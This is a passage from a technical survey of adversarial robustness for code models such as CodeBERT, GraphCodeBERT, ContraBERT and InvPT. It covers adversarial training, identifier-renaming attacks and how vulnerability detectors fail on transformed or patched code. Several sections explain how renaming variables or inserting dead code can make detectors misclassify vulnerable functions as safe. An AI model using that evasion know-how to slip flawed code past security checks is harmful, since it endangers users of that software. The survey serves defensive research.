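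Most of the improvement comes from the schedule. Adding SAT to ContraCode provides 10.8 of the 11.7 points of robustness gained in Python summarisation, and the adversarial pretraining adds between 0.2 and 1.1 points to each score in the table. The paper has no results for SAT on a network without pretraining, so it is unclear whether SAT preserves something from pretraining or is just a better way to do adversarial training.

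The clone detection results are weak evidence about robustness, because the attack lowers ContraCode's score by only 0.4 points. In ContraCode's own clone test, the worst of 16 variants lowered the score by 17 points, but that adversary ran whole compiler passes over the program, while this one edits a single place. Code completion requires equivariance, meaning that the correct output should change to match renamed variables in the input, so its robust score is meaningful only if the expected answer uses any new variable names.

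### More edits and other edits

When trained against one edit per program, CLAWSAT was also robust to several edits. With five places edited, its F1 on Python summarisation fell from 40.7 to 38.1, while ContraCode's fell from 29.0 to 25.1.

Jia and colleagues also varied the transformations used in pretraining and fine-tuning, and tested every version against the full attack. A model trained only on replacements in both stages scored 39.8 under attack, almost as much as one trained on all the transformations. A model trained only on inserted statements scored 35.2. So training on replacements seems to carry over to insertions better than the reverse. But both kinds of edit put a misleading word into the program, so this is a mild test of robustness to transformations left out of training.

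The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that SAT preserves robustness from pretraining. If it did, a model pretrained on replacements and fine-tuned on insertions should still have some protection against replacements. That model scored 35.0, no better than the model never trained on replacements.

The adversary is also weaker than it could have been, because it edits the program at a random place, while the stronger attack of Srikant and colleagues chooses where to edit. It also uses the same gradient method in training and testing, so CLAWSAT was not tested against a different kind of attack, such as that of Springer and colleagues, which uses repeated frequent words.

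### SPACE: moving names without changing the program

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, trained against an adversary that generates no new programs at all. Their method, SPACE, changes the vectors that the network looks up for the tokens of a program. Unlike words, vectors can move in small steps along the gradient. Training solves

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

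where X contains the program's token vectors, δ the shifts, ε the limit on their size, f_θ the model and y the correct answer.

If every vector could move, the adversary might push `<` towards `<=` and change what the program means. SPACE therefore shifts only the vectors of identifiers, such as the names of variables and functions, and shifts every occurrence of a name equally. In `f`, all three occurrences of `total` get the same shift, while `for`, `if` and `==` don't change. For each batch, the model runs three times, first on the original vectors and then with increasingly harmful shifts, and the weight update uses the average gradient.

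The table shows results for GraphCodeBERT, an encoder similar to CodeBERT that also takes the data flow between variables as input. The task was to detect defects in C functions. MHM and ALERT are attacks that rename identifiers, and their columns give the share of correct predictions that each attack overturned.

| Training | Accuracy | MHM success | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06 | 55.17 | 76.95 |
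| Augmentation with transformed programs | 63.47 | 56.24 | 75.91 |
| Adversarial shifts of all tokens | 64.45 | 52.36 | 73.53 |
| Random shifts of identifiers | 65.08 | 50.27 | 69.54 |
| SPACE | 66.12 | 44.32 | 65.89 |

SPACE improves the results in every column, and restricting the shifts to identifiers matters, since even random shifts of identifiers work better than adversarial shifts of all tokens. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two in accuracy could be due to chance. But SPACE also improved code search in all six languages tested, raising GraphCodeBERT's average mean reciprocal rank from 0.713 to 0.724.

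The protection is still weak. Even after SPACE training, the ALERT attack overturns two thirds of the model's correct predictions, so the model is right both before and after the attack on only about 23% of functions, up from 15% with ordinary training. Random guessing between two labels would be right on half of the attacked functions.

This may be partly because a small shift approximates a real renaming poorly. Replacing `total` with `uq` can move the vector far beyond ε, and the new name may split into a different number of tokens. SPACE also never adds, removes or reorders tokens, so it doesn't cover inserted code or rewritten loops.

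Some protection may still extend to such edits. Li and colleagues built a harder search test from three of the most damaging transformations used by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, including renaming. On this test, GraphCodeBERT's score fell by 0.066 with ordinary training and by 0.021 with SPACE. They did not report results for each transformation, so renaming could account for much of the difference.

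Han and colleagues later retested SPACE on CodeBERT and confirmed that it improves both accuracy and robustness. Accuracy in defect detection rose from 61.9% to 64.2%, and the average success rate of three attacks fell from 42.4% to 27.3%. For CODA, the attack that targets code structure, the rate fell from 44.4% to 28.6%. Han and colleagues' own defence, which only scrambles names and takes a vote over the predictions for 100 scrambled copies, cut it to 11.7%, so CODA seems to depend heavily on names too.

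In the same comparison, RoPGen, which trains on real rewrites of coding style, protected models better than SPACE. In clone detection, the CODA attack succeeded in 10.5% of cases against RoPGen and 21.0% against SPACE. Shifting vectors, as SPACE does, is convenient, but models seem to learn more about structure from real rewrites.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

CLAWSAT and SPACE each improved both accuracy and robustness, so a trade-off between them is not inevitable for code, at least in small models facing an attacker who mostly changes words. A theoretical result from Tsipras and colleagues suggests why the attacker's limits matter. They constructed a task with one cue that is right 95% of the time and many weak cues that are almost always right when combined. The adversary can reverse all the weak cues at once but cannot reverse the first cue. The researchers proved that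 a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

Names in a program are like the weak cues. If an attacker can change all of them, a robust model cannot rely on them and may be less accurate as a result. But CLAWSAT's attacker edits one to five places, so the model can still use names as long as it does not rely too much on any single one.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers a more hopeful result, proving that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever inputs from different classes are far enough apart. For programs, the equivalent condition is that no two programs with different labels can be rewritten into the same variant. This always holds if the label depends only on what the program does. It can fail for summaries, because a function that averages prices and one that averages temperatures may be identical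 except for their names, yet need different descriptions.

Even when a perfect classifier exists, training may not find it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with linear regression. Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁ and that the training data does not constrain the weights of x₁ and x₂, so both stay at 0. Now add a variant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 each, which moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If x₂ has more than three times the variance of x₁ in ordinary data, the error on ordinary data goes up, even though the added example was labelled correctly.

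Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the loss of accuracy for image classifiers shrank with more training data. In linear regression, they could remove the loss by having an ordinary model label extra data for the robust one. This would be easy to try on code because unlabelled code is plentiful. But *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in its setting, adversarial training usually leaves a fixed loss of accuracy even with unlimited data.

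Adversarial variants of code are still valid programs, which may give code an advantage over images but does not by itself prevent a loss of accuracy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that training on adversarial images improves accuracy when they still look like real data, unlike images with the usual pixel noise. In the CLAWSAT experiments, ordinary adversarial training also used valid programs, but it lowered the accuracy of the network without pretraining on all four tasks, by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

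Newer results are mixed. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on variants with changed names and structure improved robustness to other attacks on three tasks, with no noticeable loss on ordinary code. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares fine-tuning on perturbed and on ordinary data for larger models that write code. Perturbed data made the seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama more robust, but the share of unperturbed tasks it solved fell from 37.9% to 37.5%. DeepSeek-Coder, which started out more robust, gained less robustness, and its share of unperturbed tasks solved fell from 51.5% to 50.0%.

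## Vulnerability detection: training on one transformation and testing on another

A vulnerability detector reads a piece of code, usually a single function, and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. This C function has none:

```c
int lookup(unsigned i, int fallback) {
    int table[16] = {0};
    if (i < 16)
        return table[i];
    return fallback;
}
```

With `i <= 16` in the condition, the function would read past the end of the table whenever `i` is 16. A good detector changes its answer for that one extra character, but keeps it if a programmer renames `fallback` or adds a comment. Training on variants can teach a model to ignore harmless changes, but the experiments so far mostly tested models on kinds of change they had seen in training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for example, tested new sequences of familiar edits. Researchers have since given vulnerability detectors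 a harder test, using transformations that were absent from their training.

### Why augment vulnerability data

Labelling vulnerabilities takes a lot of work. For Devign, a widely used collection of C functions from the projects FFmpeg and QEMU, a team of four security researchers spent 600 working hours classifying code changes. Inserting artificial flaws into safe code takes less work, but an inserted flaw may not fit the surrounding code and may be harmless there. Transforming real vulnerable functions also takes little work, and it keeps the real flaw.

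It is less clear that rewriting code is the best kind of augmentation. Dong (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Boosting Source Code Learning*, compared several kinds on tasks that included bug detection and clone detection, though not vulnerability detection. Linear interpolation, which blends two training examples, improved both accuracy and robustness. It takes the vectors x_i and x_j of two programs, with their labels y_i and y_j, and computes

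x = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

y = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

With λ = 0.8, a blend of a buggy and a correct program gets the label "80% buggy". No program corresponds to the blended vector, but training on it encourages the model's output to change gradually between examples. Dong's own method, MixCode, blends original programs with refactored ones and did better than adding the refactored programs as they are. Dong also found that augmented code can be useful even with slightly broken syntax.

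In *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that refactoring often brings small and inconsistent gains, so they randomly swap and delete parts of the code instead. They also train the model to match each function with an automatically generated comment. The whole method improved F1 by up to 13.37% over fine-tuning on code alone. However, random deletion is risky for this task. Deleting the line `if (i < 16)` from `lookup` creates a flaw, but the model would still learn to treat the result like the safe original.

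### Testing every pair of transformations

Most studies of augmentation used the same or closely related transformations for training and testing. Risse and Böhme (2024), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, trained detectors on one transformation and tested them on another, for every pair in a set of eleven. They call a transformation semantics-preserving if it neither adds nor removes a vulnerability, which is a looser condition than leaving the program's behaviour unchanged. For example, one of their transformations reorders a function's parameters, which would break any code that still passes arguments in the old order.

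Their procedure, Algorithm 1, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original training set Tr and test it on the original test set Te. This gives the baseline score s(Tr, Te).
2. For each transformation k, apply k to the test set and test the same model on the result, Te_k.
3. Apply k to the training set as well, train a new model on the result, Tr_k, and test it on Te_k.
4. Test that new model on Te_j for every other transformation j.

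The output consists of three averages, each measured against the baseline:

- No augmentation: the mean of s(Tr, Te_k) − s(Tr, Te) over all k
- Same transformation: the mean of s(Tr_k, Te_k) − s(Tr, Te) over all k
- Different transformation: the mean of s(Tr_k, Te_j) − s(Tr, Te) over all pairs with j ≠ k

With eleven transformations there are 110 such pairs. Risse and Böhme ran the algorithm on six pretrained models, GraphCodeBERT and five from the public leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models. All six read code as a sequence of tokens. They measured accuracy on the CodeXGLUE version of Devign, where 45.6% of the functions are labeled vulnerable, and F1 on VulDeePecker, where 28.7% are.

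The transformations differed widely in the harm they did to models without augmentation:

| Transformation of the test code | Loss of accuracy on CodeXGLUE, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding whitespace, renaming the parameters, renaming the function, removing comments | About 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6, depending on the model |
| Defining an empty function and calling it | 1.8 to 18.1 |
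| Inserting code from the training set as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |

The other transformations were inserting an ordinary comment, inserting code that never runs, moving the body into a separate function, and applying one of the ten at random to each function. Inserting a comment hurt UniXcoder, the top model on the leaderboard, much more than the other models, while moving the body mainly hurt CodeBERT. A comment can't affect whether a function is safe, so a model that reacts to it must rely on words or patterns that happened to occur with one label in training.

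These are the average changes for each kind of training, in points:

| Training data | CodeXGLUE accuracy | VulDeePecker F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same transformation as in the test | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different transformation | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the transformation used in testing restored about two thirds of the lost performance on each dataset, averaged over the models. Models trained on a different transformation did slightly worse on average than models trained without augmentation. Risse and Böhme conclude that augmentation helps only against the transformations used in training, because the models overfit to features that those transformations introduce.

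Some of the 110 pairs do not strictly test held-out transformations. In 20 of them, one side is the random mixture, which includes the transformation on the other side. The transformations also include two kinds of renaming and two kinds of inserted comment. This overlap should have made transfer easier, which makes the lack of any average benefit more surprising.

Adversarial training did no better. In the first version of the study, *Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), Risse and Böhme trained three of the models with the method of Yefet and colleagues, which inserts a variable declaration with the most damaging name, and tested them on the eleven transformations. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for VulBERTa, fell by 1.4 for CoTexT and stayed the same for PLBART. This method makes only one kind of edit, so the result doesn't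 rule out transfer from adversarial training with more varied edits.

### How large the effects are

The CodeXGLUE test set has about 2,700 functions, so a loss of 2.5 points is about 68 functions, and the extra loss of 0.7 points from training on a different transformation is 19. All six models had this extra loss on CodeXGLUE, ranging from 0.5 to 0.8 points, so it is probably not chance. On VulDeePecker, four models did worse after training on a different transformation, but GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better.

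The effects sound larger as percentages, which is how the paper reports them. Risse and Böhme report that training on a different transformation increased the loss by 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. These figures appear to be averages of each model's percentage increase, which gives a lot of weight to models whose loss was small to begin with. For example, CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker grew from 0.6 points to 2.0, an increase of more than 200%. Comparing the average losses, 4.3 and 5.9 points, gives an increase of 37%.

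However, these detectors average only 65.7% accuracy on CodeXGLUE, where always answering "safe" would be right about 54% of the time. A loss of 2.5 points is therefore more than a fifth of their improvement over that baseline.

VulBERTa and PLBART lost only about two points each in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Hort and colleagues' finding that about half of the two models' predictions changed after they transformed the input. Both results could be true if nearly as many predictions became right as became wrong, but that seems unlikely with so many changes.

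The labels are another weak point. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that CodeXGLUE labels as vulnerable, 68 did contain a vulnerability, 23 did not, and they could not decide on the other 9 within ten minutes each. If the same rate holds for the whole dataset, about a tenth of its labels are wrong, even if every "safe" label is correct. Risse and Böhme expect the comparisons between kinds of training to hold anyway, since they all use the same labels. That is reasonable for random label errors, which tend to shrink such differences because a model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one on a mislabelled function is scored as having improved. But errors that correlate with a visible feature, such as a function's length, would teach the models to rely on that feature. Models trained on cleaner data might then be less fragile than these.

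### Replacing the training set or adding to it

Augmentation usually means adding variants to the original programs, but Risse and Böhme define it as applying a transformation to every function in a dataset. In their Algorithm 1, the transformed training set replaces the original one, so the models never train on a function together with its variant. An original function stays in the training set only when the transformation has nothing to change, as when it removes comments from a function that has none.

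This affects what a model can learn. Suppose the transformation inserts a comment. With the usual method, the model trains on `lookup` with and without the comment, under the same label, so it can learn to ignore the comment. With replacement, every training function has a comment, so the model has no examples of how to classify code without one. Testing it on code with reordered parameters, for example, then changes two things at once, because the familiar comments are missing and the parameters are in an unfamiliar order.

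The models probably did worse than without augmentation because transformed code replaced the ordinary code in their training data. In an appendix, Risse and Böhme measured how much accuracy the models trained on one transformation lost when tested on code with another transformation instead of ordinary code. The losses were very similar to those of models trained on ordinary code. If the loss is again about 2.5 points, the other 0.7 of the 3.2 points must come from lower accuracy on ordinary code. On this reading, training on one transformation made the models slightly less accurate on ordinary code and did not change how much accuracy they lost on new transformations.

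Ordinary augmentation would probably avoid losing the 0.7 points, since it keeps the original programs in the training data. It is less likely to recover the other 2.5, because adding commented copies can teach the model to ignore comments but not the order of parameters. So robustness to one transformation may well fail to carry over to others under ordinary augmentation too, although this experiment does not test that.

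Training on a mix of transformations helps somewhat against one the model has not seen. In another experiment on CodeXGLUE, Risse and Böhme left out one transformation, applied one of the other nine at random to each training function, and tested on the one left out. All six models recovered some of their lost accuracy, doing better than when trained on a single different transformation but worse than when trained on the one used in testing. Risse and Böhme had expected this because the set contains groups of similar transformations. For example, when ordinary comments are left out, the model still trains on functions with code inserted as a comment. Leaving out whole groups, such as every transformation that involves comments, would show whether variety also helps against unfamiliar kinds of change.

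### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when a change does matter. To test for this, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs. They took the 13,100 vulnerable functions in the CodeXGLUE data and looked up the later, fixed version of each one in the FFmpeg and QEMU repositories. A model that ignores the fix gives both versions the same answer, so it is right about one of them and scores 50%.

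The table shows accuracy for models trained on the standard data and for models trained on the pairs.

| Model | Standard training, standard test | Standard training, pairs test | Pairs training, pairs test | Pairs training, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | 41.4 | 61.6 | 54.6 |
| CoTexT | 67.3 | 50.3 | 60.7 | 57.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5 | 34.2 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1 | 29.4 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
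| VulBERTa | 63.9 | 52.7 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| PLBART | 63.3 | 52.4 | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Average | 65.7 | 43.4 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

After standard training, the models averaged 43.4% on the pairs. Risse and Böhme conclude that they can't tell a vulnerable function from its patch. This describes CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBART well, but the scores of the other three are too low for it. Let c be the share of pairs on which a model gets both versions right, and r the share on which it gets both wrong. On all other pairs it gives the same answer twice and is right once, so

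accuracy = 1/2 + (c − r)/2

CodeBERT's accuracy was 29.4%, so the share of pairs on which it got both versions wrong must be 41 percentage points larger than the share on which it got both right. It therefore called the vulnerable version safe and the fixed version vulnerable on at least 41% of the pairs. Reversing all its answers would give an accuracy of 70.6%, far above the 57.1% it reached after training on such pairs.

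Risse and Böhme do not explain this pattern. The two halves of the dataset come from different sources, so a difference in formatting might be the cause, but then training on the pairs should have produced much higher scores. Developers also fix some functions more than once, so a fixed function may often resemble a version of the same function labeled vulnerable in the training data. Until someone finds the cause, the three scores near 50% are the safer evidence. Wrong labels can't explain those scores. If 23% of the "vulnerable" functions are actually safe, a perfect detector would call both versions safe in those pairs and still score about 88%.

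Training on the pairs helped only a little. The models reached 59.8% on new pairs and 55.9% on the standard test set, where always answering "safe" would score about 54%. One reason may be that a single function often doesn't contain enough information. Even without its check, `lookup` would be harmless in a program that only calls it with small values of `i`. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% of the techniques treat the task as a yes-or-no question about one function.

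In the first version of the study, Risse and Böhme also tested whether augmentation with harmless transformations helps on the pairs. For the three models near 50%, average accuracy was 51.8% without augmentation and 51.7% with it. This is expected, because in harmless transformations the model sees only changes it should ignore.

### Injected bugs as negatives

Contrastive learning could teach a model both lessons if the negative pairs contained programs that look alike but behave differently. ContraCode and Corder use unrelated programs as negatives, and an encoder can usually tell these apart without relying on details such as whether a comparison uses `<` or `<=`. *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (Ding, Buratti and colleagues, 2021) introduced DISCO, a method that creates both a positive and a negative example from each program.

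The positive partner is an equivalent variant with renamed variables, renamed function calls or reordered declarations. The negative partner contains an injected bug, of one of six kinds based on common security flaws. DISCO can:

- replace a data type with a smaller one, so that large values overflow
- remove a pointer's initial value or set the pointer to NULL
- delete a small if-statement or change its comparison operator
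- use a different variable from the same part of the program
- remove a variable's initial value, or set a divisor to zero
- add, remove or swap the arguments of a function call

In `lookup`, DISCO might change `i < 16` to `i <= 16` or delete the check. The random deletion that Dong and colleagues use can also delete the check, but they train the model to treat the result like the original, while DISCO trains the model to tell the two apart.

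For a batch of N programs, the loss for a program with vector h is

L = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ_n ( exp(sim(h, h_n⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(h, h_n⁻)/τ) ) ]

where h⁺ is the vector of its equivalent variant, h_n⁺ and h_n⁻ are the vectors of the equivalent and buggy variants of the n-th program in the batch, sim is the cosine similarity and the temperature τ is 0.05. The sum includes the program's own buggy variant. Suppose the equivalent variant has a similarity of 0.9 to the program, the buggy one 0.85, and all the unrelated programs 0.1. The exponentials are e¹⁸ for the equivalent variant, e¹⁷ for the buggy one and e² for each unrelated program. The equivalent variant gets 73% of the total, the buggy one gets practically all of the rest, and the loss is 0.31. Without buggy variants the loss would be almost zero, and the encoder would have nothing left to learn from this program.

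Some of the negatives made by injecting bugs are still equivalent to the original program. For example, removing the initial value from `int i = 0` changes nothing if the next line sets `i` to 0 again. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that an injected change may not create a security flaw, but for this loss it only has to change the program's behaviour.

They pretrained a 12-layer Transformer on less than a gigabyte of C code and fine-tuned it on two vulnerability datasets, CodeXGLUE and REVEAL. Risse and Böhme also used CodeXGLUE. REVEAL comes from Chromium and the Linux distribution Debian, and only about one in eleven of its functions is vulnerable.

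| Pretraining | REVEAL, F1 | CodeXGLUE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLM | 36.9 | 61.8 |
| MLM and equivalent variants | 42.6 | 64.4 |
| MLM, equivalent variants and injected bugs | 44.2 | 63.6 |
| All of these, and predicting syntax-tree types | 46.4 | 63.8 |

The injected bugs raised F1 by 1.6 points on REVEAL but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on CodeXGLUE. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets' contents. REVEAL includes thousands of functions in both a vulnerable and a fixed version, often only a few tokens apart, while CodeXGLUE has no such pairs. If they are right, buggy negatives help models tell vulnerable functions from their fixed versions, which the models tested on VulnPatchPairs failed to do.

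The evidence for this is thin, though. A model that has learned to recognise fixed functions should raise fewer false alarms, but most of the gain on REVEAL came from finding more of the vulnerable functions. Recall rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, while precision rose only from 38.6% to 39.4%. A Transformer without any pretraining scored 43.4 on REVEAL, 0.8 points less than the version with injected bugs. DISCO predates VulnPatchPairs, and Ding and colleagues did not report how often their model classifies both versions of a function correctly. They also did not test it on transformed code, so they did not measure whether learning to notice small changes makes a model react to harmless ones as well.

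The later *CONCORD* (2023) also pretrains a model with buggy copies as negatives. It criticises Corder and ContraCode for lacking negatives that resemble the original program but behave differently.

### Teaching the model what each statement does

*ConceptCoder* (Rahman, Tong and Le, 2026) uses extra labels on ordinary code instead of variants. The labels come from seven "concepts" that matter for common memory errors, including allocating memory, freeing it, accessing a buffer and checking a bound. A program analysis tool labels every statement with the concepts that apply to it. In `lookup`, the line that declares the table is a memory allocation, `if (i < 16)` is a bounds check, and `return table[i]` is a buffer access.

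The model first learns to predict these labels, then trains on both tasks together with the loss

L = λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_vuln

where L_concept penalises wrong concepts, L_vuln penalises wrong answers about vulnerability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The vulnerability prediction takes the predicted concepts as its input. Since renaming a variable doesn't change what a statement does, a detector that works from concepts should depend less on names.

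Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned nine open language models with three to eight billion parameters each, much larger than the encoders above. On a dataset with four types of memory error, average F1 rose from 66.3 with standard fine-tuning to 72.2 with ConceptCoder. On a broader dataset with 134 types of flaw, it rose from 55.1 to 58.5, even though the concepts came only from the four memory errors.

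They then tested robustness by renaming variables in functions and adding dead code that called other functions. The new names and calls had appeared only with the opposite label in training, so a vulnerable function got names that the model had seen only in safe functions. Every model did better with ConceptCoder, and average F1 on these functions rose from 18.3 to 26.3. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder gained the most, from 11.9 to 27.1, and CodeLlama gained the least, from 30.2 to 32.6.

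This is a gain on held-out transformations, because the models had not trained on any transformed code. But the models remain fragile. On transformed functions from the dataset of memory errors, scores fell by an average of 48 points for the standard models and 46 for the ConceptCoder models. Most of the eight-point gain therefore reflects ConceptCoder's six-point lead on ordinary code.

These losses are much larger than those reported by Risse and Böhme, whose models lost about one point when parameters got random names. The models, datasets and metrics differ, and the harder test also inserted dead code, but much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies chose the names. A random name gives a detector no evidence either way, whereas a name that appeared only in safe functions during training can push a detector that relies on such associations strongly toward predicting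 that the code is safe. A detector that looks robust to random renaming can therefore still lose most of its F1 when someone chooses the names based on its training data.

The security concepts themselves may not be responsible for the improvement. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on labels with no direct connection to vulnerabilities, such as loop headers, constant assignments and jumps. These models averaged 70.8 on the memory errors, so the neutral labels produced more than three quarters of the gain on ordinary code. Any labels that make the model attend to individual statements may help. The robustness test did not include these models.

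The concepts also leave out details that distinguish some vulnerable functions from their patched versions. A patch that adds a missing bounds check gives the function a bounds-check label, which could help the detector. But `i < 16` and `i <= 16` get the same label, so the model still has to learn that difference from the code itself.

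## From ContraBERT to InvPT: further pretraining of existing encoders

Adversarial fine-tuning protects a model for one task, and pretraining a new encoder takes a lot of data and computing time. Continuing the pretraining of a published encoder on transformed code takes less of both, and every model later fine-tuned from that encoder can benefit. CoCoSoDa had already continued UniXcoder's pretraining to improve code search. *ContraBERT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to make them more robust.

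Liu and colleagues first tested how sensitive the two encoders were to variable renaming. They used POJ104, a collection of C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems, where the task is to find other solutions to the same problem. They renamed up to eight variables in each program that an encoder had handled correctly. With eight renamed, the accuracy of both encoders fell to about 40%.

### ContraBERT's nine operators

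ContraBERT trains on functions together with their comments, and it changes both. Five operators change the code: renaming the function, renaming variables, inserting dead code, swapping two independent statements, and deleting a line. As in ContraCode, deleting a line does not preserve behaviour. Four more operators change the comment: translating it into German and back, deleting a word, switching two words, and repeating a word.

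As in ContraCode, the contrastive training uses InfoNCE with a queue of stored vectors; this queue holds 65,536. It pairs the original function and its comment with a randomly chosen variant. The total loss is the MLM loss plus half the contrastive loss. Training took about two days on four GPUs.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the training nine times, leaving out a different operator each time. The table shows the accuracy with eight renamed variables, as a percentage of the programs that each encoder had handled correctly before. None of the encoders had been fine-tuned.

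| Further pretraining | Starting from CodeBERT | Starting from GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 40 | about 40 |
| All nine operators | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Without variable renaming | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| Without one of the other eight | 61.6 to 63.9 | 61.2 to 64.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every operator contributes to robustness, but most of the contributions are small. The third row is more informative. With variable renaming as a held-out transformation, the encoders did worse than with no further pretraining. The rows are based on somewhat different sets of programs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about ten points.

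A plausible cause is that the other code operators leave most variable names unchanged. An encoder can then lower the contrastive loss by matching a function to its variant through the names they share. If this is right, contrastive training can make an encoder less robust to rewrites that its training didn't include.

### The effect on ordinary code

On ordinary code, ContraBERT improved clone detection, measured by mean average precision at R (MAP@R). For each query program, R is the number of other solutions to the same problem, and the model lists the R programs most similar to the query. Each correct program scores the precision up to that point in the list, each wrong one scores 0, and the query's score is the sum divided by R. If R is 3 and only the first and third programs are correct, the score is (1 + 0 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56, or 56 on a scale from 0 to 100.

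| Further pretraining | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| MLM on original and transformed data | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| Contrastive loss only | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| Both | 90.5 | 90.1 |

The two objectives together did much better than either one alone. With the contrastive loss alone, CodeBERT's share of exactly correct translations from Java to C# fell from 59.0% to 34.6%. Code search improved by less than 0.01 in mean reciprocal rank. Liu and colleagues did not test the encoders trained on only one objective on programs with renamed variables, so their results can't show whether MLM weakens the protection against renaming, as it seemed to do in ContraCode.

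### Identifying authors

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested ContraBERT on a task that its developers had not considered. They fine-tuned seven models to recognise which of 198 programmers had written a solution to a problem on the website LeetCode. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions in 28 ways, and kept the 35,498 variants that LeetCode still accepted and in which GPT-4o had made only the requested change.

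The variants caused errors in 17.8% of cases for CodeBERT and 15.7% for its ContraBERT version. For GraphCodeBERT, the rate was 17.9% without ContraBERT and 16.6% with it. On programs that all the compared models had attributed correctly, ContraBERT lowered the rate from 13.4% to 11.0% for CodeBERT, but only from 11.8% to 11.2% for GraphCodeBERT.

Dipongkor and colleagues report that ContraBERT has a substantial advantage against renaming and reordering, which are among its training operators. The advantage can't be very large for variable renaming, because GPT-4o's renaming fooled all five encoders tested between 18% and 25% of the time. ALERT, which searches for harmful names, fooled the same encoders 67% to 80% of the time. So ContraBERT resists random or stylistic renaming a little better, but it doesn't resist an attack like ALERT.

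Authorship is an unusual test for invariance because the right answer depends on style. An encoder that ignored names and the choice of loops would lose some of the best clues to who wrote a program. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 embedding models published between 2022 and 2025, without fine-tuning them. Models that were better at finding solutions to the same problem in other programming languages tended to be worse at finding other programs by the same author, with a correlation of −0.93. One model, CodeR, had a correct program among its first ten results in 99.6% of searches by problem but only 48.1% of searches by author. For Llama-Embed-8B, the figures were 14.2% and 97.3%.

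Fine-tuning may avoid the conflict because it can teach an encoder to use style again. After fine-tuning on the LeetCode programs, ContraBERT attributed 66% of them correctly, compared with 60% for CodeBERT and 66% for GraphCodeBERT.

### InvPT's six rewrites

InvPT, short for invariant pretraining, is the method that He and colleagues introduced three years after ContraBERT. It also continues the pretraining of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and of ContraBERT itself, but uses only code. Its six operators all aim to preserve behaviour:

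| Rewrite | Before | After | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename all variables | `total` | `uq` | New names are all different |
| While-loop to for-loop | `while (p) {B}` | `for (; p; ) {B}` | None |
| For-loop to while-loop | `for (init; p; inc) {B}` | `init; while (p) {B; inc}` | No `continue` in `B` |
| Expand an increment | `x++` | `x += 1` | Nothing else uses the value of `x++` |
| Expand an assignment | `x += 1` | `x = x + 1` | `x` is a number |
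| Reverse an if-statement | `if (p) {B1} else {B2}` | `if (!p) {B2} else {B1}` | None |

The condition on increments is there because `y = x++` gives `y` the old value of `x`, while `x += 1` evaluates to the new one. In Python, only renaming, expanded assignments and reversed if-statements apply.

Each training variant contains one kind of rewrite, while the robustness test applies all the available ones in sequence. This is the function `f` in C, followed by what it might look like in the test:

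```c
int f(int *nums, int len) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) {
        if (nums[i] % 2 == 0) {
            total += nums[i];
        }
    }
    return total;
}

int f(int *qz, int wk) {
    int uq = 0;
    {
        int xj = 0;
        while (xj < wk) {
            if (!(qz[xj] % 2 == 0)) {
            } else {
                uq = uq + qz[xj];
            }
            xj = xj + 1;
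        }
    }
    return uq;
}
```

InvPT also trains on easier pairs, in which both programs are the same function with different tokens hidden. He and colleagues call this self-contrast.

### Two variants of one function in a batch

InvPT does not keep a queue of old vectors. Its negatives come from the current batch of 256 pairs, so a typical program has 510 of them. This design has a problem when the batch contains two pairs made from the same function. The paper's example has four pairs made from functions A, B, C and A again. The originals take positions 0 to 3 and their variants take positions 4 to 7:

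| Function | Original | Variant |
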